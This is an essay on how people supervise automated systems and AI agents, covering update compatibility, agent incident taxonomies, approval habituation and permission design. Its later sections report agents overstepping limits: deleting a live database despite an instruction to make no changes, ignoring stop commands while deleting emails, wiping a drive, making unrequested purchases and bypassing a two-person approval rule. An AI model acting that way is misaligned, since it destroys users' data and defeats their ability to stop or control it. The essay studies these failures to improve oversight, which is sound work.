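The NTSB concluded that the Navy's poor oversight led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and that the design of the touchscreens made mistakes more likely. Some sailors on the bridge had come from another ship with different controls. More practice on this ship might have helped them, but they would still have had to notice a small change on a screen in busy waters.

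In 2019, the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on ships with this system, after sailors said in surveys that they wanted them. Everyone nearby can see if one lever is further forward than the other, and the person holding them can feel it. This should make a mismatch between the propellers easier to notice, but it wouldn't prevent the crew from accidentally transferring the steering.

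### What case studies can establish about causes

An accident can prove that a particular failure is possible. The loss of the F/A-18 proved that putting launchers on standby didn't guarantee that anyone would recheck a target before firing, and the *Vincennes* incident showed that a crew could have correct data and still misread it. Investigators can also find out what a manual left out or what a screen displayed. These findings can justify fixing an obvious fault, but they aren't enough to determine how much each fault contributed to the accident.

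One reason is that accident reports contain little information about crews who had no accident. Suppose eight of ten crews in accidents had practised only routine drills. If eight in ten of all crews had trained this way, nothing would suggest that the training increased the risk. If only four in ten had, crews trained this way would be six times as likely as other crews to have an accident. The accident reports would look the same in both cases.

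The number of accidents doesn't show the failure rate unless we also know how many times an accident could have happened. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success despite the friendly-fire deaths, because the system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board also noted that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one fatal mistake per million observations, two million observations would lead to two such accidents on average. That may still be far too many, but two accidents alone don't show that crews usually handled friendly aircraft badly.

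People who know how an event ended can also overestimate how obvious the right decision was. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he hadn't stopped the attack after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Missing records make such judgements harder, and the Defense Science Board often found too few data to determine exactly what had caused the Patriot accidents.

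It is also hard to tell which remedy worked. Boeing changed the software and regulators changed the training before the 737 MAX returned to service, so the absence of another MCAS crash can't show how much either change helped. Serious accidents are rare enough that a few years can pass without one even if a change was useless.

Near misses provide some of the missing comparisons and can reveal factors that an investigator who studied only the crash would miss. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of the same aircraft, but a different crew landed safely. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit reportedly helped them find the switches that stopped it. This crew had the same faulty software and the same gap in their manuals as the crew that crashed, which suggests that the extra pilot may have made the difference.

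## Do these methods work for AI systems that change often or act alone for hours?

Pilots and Patriot crews train on equipment that can stay much the same for years. An AI developer can replace a model overnight, and its operators may not notice. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that such changes make it much harder to maintain an accurate mental model. AI agents create a different problem, because they may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks what they did.

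### When a more accurate model makes people do worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an update changes where a system fails, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. A shorter version of the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describes an experiment with the assembly-line game, in which workers learned when to doubt an adviser called Marvin. Marvin was correct on 80% of the objects until the 75th of 150 rounds, when the researchers replaced it with a version that was correct on 85%.

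Some workers got a new version that was wrong only about objects the old one had also got wrong. If the old Marvin failed on blue squares, for example, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. Other workers got a version that made mistakes on objects the old one had got right. They did worse than they would have without an update, even though the new version was more accurate, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

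An update that changes the pattern of Marvin's errors can cost workers money under the game's payments (4 cents gained for accepting right advice, 16 lost for accepting wrong advice). Suppose all of the updated Marvin's errors fall outside the old pattern. Before the update, a worker who knew the pattern earned $3.20 per 100 objects by accepting advice on the 80 that Marvin got right. After it, the same policy earns only 20 cents, because Marvin is now wrong about 15 of those 80. A worker who learns the new pattern earns $3.40. Compared with earnings before the update, the worker loses $3.00 per 100 objects until they learn the new pattern, and gains only 20 cents per 100 afterwards. If learning takes 30 objects, the worker needs another 450 to recover the loss.

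### Compatible updates

Programmers call an update backward compatible if older software still works with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the same idea to people. An update is compatible with an operator's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the operator trusts the system and the old version was right. A developer with thousands of users can't track each person's mental model, so the researchers also define a general score:

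compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update adds no new errors. Suppose the developer of the photograph classifier has two possible updates, and each gets 93 out of 100 photographs right. The operator has learned to accept the classifier's labels by day and override them at night.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
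|---|---|---|---|
| Day photographs right (of 80) | 78 | 78 | 73 |
| Night photographs right (of 20) | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Classifier's total | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Old right answers that stay right (of 90) | – | 90 | 85 |
| Compatibility score | – | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Operator's total with the old habit | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Operator's total with the best day and night policy | 94 | 94 | 93 |

Update B makes the classifier more accurate but the operator less accurate. An operator who keeps the old habit accepts the classifier's five new daytime errors and overrules it at night, when it now makes no errors. An operator who learns to accept everything recovers to 93 correct decisions, still one fewer than before the update.

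The score of 0.94 barely reflects this. It also counts every correct answer lost in an update equally, although some matter more than others. If an update made the classifier worse only at night, the score would fall, but an operator who already overrides the classifier at night would lose nothing.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For one common type of model, the compatibility scores were 0.72, 0.66 and 0.40 respectively.

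The last figure is less informative than it looks. The researchers measured improvement by how well a model ranked patients by risk, and a model can rank patients better while classifying fewer of them correctly. With a score of 0.40, the new model must have classified fewer patients correctly if the old one was right for more than about 63% of them. An increase from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than many real updates.

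Developers can train for compatibility directly. A model learns by reducing a penalty for its errors, called a loss. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only to cases the old model got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old model got right)

The number λ sets how much weight the developer gives to avoiding new errors. In all three tasks, the researchers could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of performance, but further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, because the new model also copied the old one's mistakes. Measuring new errors requires cases with known right answers, so the λ method is harder to apply to a chatbot that writes long replies to open-ended questions.

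### Retraining and change notices

When an update isn't compatible, somebody has to tell the operators. For update B, a useful notice would explain that the classifier is now better than most reviewers at night and slightly weaker by day, and that operators should accept its labels at both times. This notice could raise the operator's score from 89 to 93. Reporting only that accuracy has risen from 90% to 93% would be true, but it would give the operator no reason to stop overriding the classifier at night.

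The developer can write such a notice after running both versions on the same photographs and sorting the new errors by kind. This works only if the new errors have something in common that operators can recognise. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* argues that an update can change a model's errors in arbitrary ways that are often impossible to summarise for people. It also objects that experts don't have time to retrain after every update, though it still treats retraining as a useful addition to compatible updates.

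Operators learn about rare failures too slowly from experience alone. If a system fails once in 200 uses, an operator has to check about 950 uses to be fairly sure of seeing two failures. At 15 checks per working day, that would take about three months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

For systems that change every few months, it makes sense to spend most of the training time on skills that updates don't affect, such as checking an output independently and using the controls. Short notices and a few deliberately planted failures can cover what does change. An organisation that chooses when to install updates can also keep the old version until its trainers have tested the new one.

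### What goes wrong with AI agents

A reviewer sees every label the classifier produces, but someone who gives a task to an AI agent may see only the result. This person's mental model has to include what the agent can access, whether it will stop on command and which of its actions can be undone.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026) studied how people's interactions with AI agents go wrong. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and picked out 950 that might involve agents. After checking the linked news reports, they kept 695. Two researchers sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, revising the definitions more than 16 times. They then independently coded a fifth of the incidents to check that they agreed.

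They also coded how much autonomy the system had at the time. Autonomy was low if a person took part in each step and high if the agent led the work while the person delegated, approved or observed. An incident could involve more than one kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
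| People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| People can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| People see the problem but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
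| People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| People become dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. A student asked an image tool for a more professional portrait, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she didn't have to use it. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card. Both systems went beyond the request, but only Operator took a real-world action before anyone could object.

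High autonomy could still bring new kinds of failure despite this finding. About two-thirds of the incidents (453) involved systems with low autonomy, many of them chatbots and voice assistants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the categories might be different if more of the incidents had involved autonomous agents.

### The controls that users lacked

Users often had no way to limit an agent without switching it off, and sometimes they couldn't switch it off quickly either. Instructions in a prompt can influence an agent, but they don't block it from acting. In one case, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, and it deleted the company's live database.

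In another case, an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting the emails of an alignment director at Meta. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but had to get to her computer to end the process. By then she had lost more than 200 emails. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but reportedly deleted an entire section of a user's drive. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

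Better expectations could have prevented some of these losses. Someone who knows that an agent may buy what it finds can remove the stored payment card first. But another coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, and training would not have given anyone time to stop it.

### What the incidents can't show about frequency

Like accident reports, the table leaves out uses that went well, so it can't show a failure rate. It lists 242 high-autonomy incidents and 453 low-autonomy ones. The high-autonomy systems would have about half the incident rate of the low-autonomy ones if people used both equally often, but more than five times the rate if people used the low-autonomy systems ten times as often.

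The databases also depend on what people notice and journalists report, so they probably contain too many severe cases and too few that companies caught internally. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the database records that their search hadn't selected and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents in all. Most high-autonomy incidents are recent, so differences between the two columns may partly reflect newer products and changing news coverage.

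### What experienced users approve

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, but users can usually turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

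Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. Interruptions rose, but the news site The Decoder reported that these users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

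Users could interrupt more often without paying more attention. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the request appears, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also aren't about catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they interrupted to provide context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

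People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start, since those who distrusted or disliked the agent had probably stopped using it. The data can't distinguish learning from complacency because they don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

### Evidence of habit

Other studies give more reason to worry about complacency. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into inline comments fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

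The rise tracked reviewers' experience rather than the date, which makes it less likely that newer agents were writing better code. The typical size of the changes also stayed the same, though their quality could still have improved. Reviewers might also have learned which changes needed less scrutiny. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare how many faulty changes each reviewer approved early on and later.

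Permission requests seem to encourage habit even more. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is tiny and came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, but these answers don't suggest skilled supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of growing trust, since people may click out of habit or tiredness.

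An agent's requests for permission are often part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. A user who spent ten seconds on each of 300 requests in a session would need 50 minutes to read them, and might still not know what they were approving.

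Habit probably explains a good part of the rise in approvals, though some users have surely also learned where to look. A company could separate the two effects by adding harmless but clearly wrong actions, called seeded failures, to the AI actions that new and experienced users review, and comparing how many each group stopped. If experienced users approved more of the right actions than new users did and stopped just as many wrong ones, they would have learned something useful.

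### Why attention lapses

An operator who knows exactly how often a system fails can still miss a failure. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 200 hours, someone who watches it for eight hours a day would wait 25 working days, on average, to see one. Knowing the rate doesn't make the watching less dull, and it may make looking away seem reasonable.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several such problems in *Ironies of Automation*. In Endsley's summary, automation can make the work left to people harder and more important. They have to watch for rare problems, which they do badly, and then take over at the hardest moments. Endsley adds that the more reliable automation is and the more it does, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over successfully.

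Joshua Brown, the driver killed in the 2016 Tesla crash, had used Autopilot for months. Wang and colleagues report that it was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and that his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The car gave seven visual and six audible warnings. A driver with his hands off the wheel may still be watching the road, but the warnings evidently didn't restore the supervision that the system required.

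People also judge their own awareness badly. Endsley cites an analysis of 37 studies that found only a weak relationship between how aware people felt and how aware they were. She also describes a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both can be true, since a driver may look around more at some times and pay less attention at others. But drivers who can't tell when their attention has lapsed won't know when to try harder to concentrate.

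### Why skill fades

Bainbridge's other concern was that operators lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

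That is a large fall in a short time. The doctors may have lost some skill, or they may have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI doing part of the work. But the two periods involved different patients, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have contributed. The result does not yet prove that AI weakens doctors' skills, but it is a good reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere.

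Training that teaches operators when to override a system can become wrong if they lose skill. If the operator's own score on night photographs fell from 16 out of 20 to 11, below the classifier's 12, overriding its labels at night would make the results worse, even though the operator's beliefs about the classifier were still correct. Operators therefore need regular tests of how well they do the task alone, as well as of what they expect from the system.

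### Practice without the system

Operators can keep their skills from fading by practising without the AI. The classifier's operator can label night photographs before seeing the classifier's answer, which adds few mistakes because the operator is better at those. Practising on live day photographs would cause more mistakes, so old ones with known answers are better. Some work allows neither option. A doctor who practises without AI on real patients may miss growths that the AI would have found, and a hospital has to weigh that against the risk that the AI is one day unavailable or wrong.

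It isn't clear how much practice is enough. An employer can start with a short unaided test every few months and increase the practice if scores fall.

### Narrower permissions and reversible actions

One agent deleted a database in nine seconds, too fast for the operator's practice to help. It used an access token meant for managing web addresses, but the token also let it delete live data. A token that allowed only the intended job would have prevented the loss, whatever the operator expected and however closely anyone was watching.

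Software can grant narrower permissions without asking for approval more often. *Options, Not Clicks* tested software that limited each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version allowed unrestricted use of the whole tool. People could still click without reading, but a careless click granted less access.

Narrow permissions also keep what operators learn in training accurate for longer. An update can quickly make "the agent is bad at tidying folders" untrue, but "the agent can't touch the backups" stays true as long as software outside the model enforces it. The limits also have to cover any access the agent gets from the person using it. When an engineer at Amazon gave the company's Kiro agent a bug to fix, the agent inherited the engineer's access and got past a rule that two people must approve changes. It then took a service offline in mainland China for about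 13 hours.

Permissions can't prevent every unwanted action, because an agent can misuse access that it needs. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they asked without breaking any permission. In such cases it helps if designers have made the action reversible in advance. For example, software can move deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty, or hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

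### Review at chosen points

People are more likely to read a few important approval requests than hundreds of trivial ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that already ask users to approve a plan instead of every step. This reduces interruptions, but a step in a sensible plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out, so the agent should also stop for approval before the riskiest steps.

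Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic estimates that they made up 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million actions. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would make eight requests per 1,000 actions. But Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the company can't see everything that its customers' software does. The model might easily classify a command to clear temporary files, like the one that wiped the drive, as harmless.

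A series of actions can also cause harm even when each one looks acceptable. For example, an agent might open a customer list, save a copy and then attach it to an email. A person who sees only the last request may not realise what is in the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. This gives the reviewer something specific to judge, but like any redesign, the screen needs an acceptance test with both harmful and legitimate requests.
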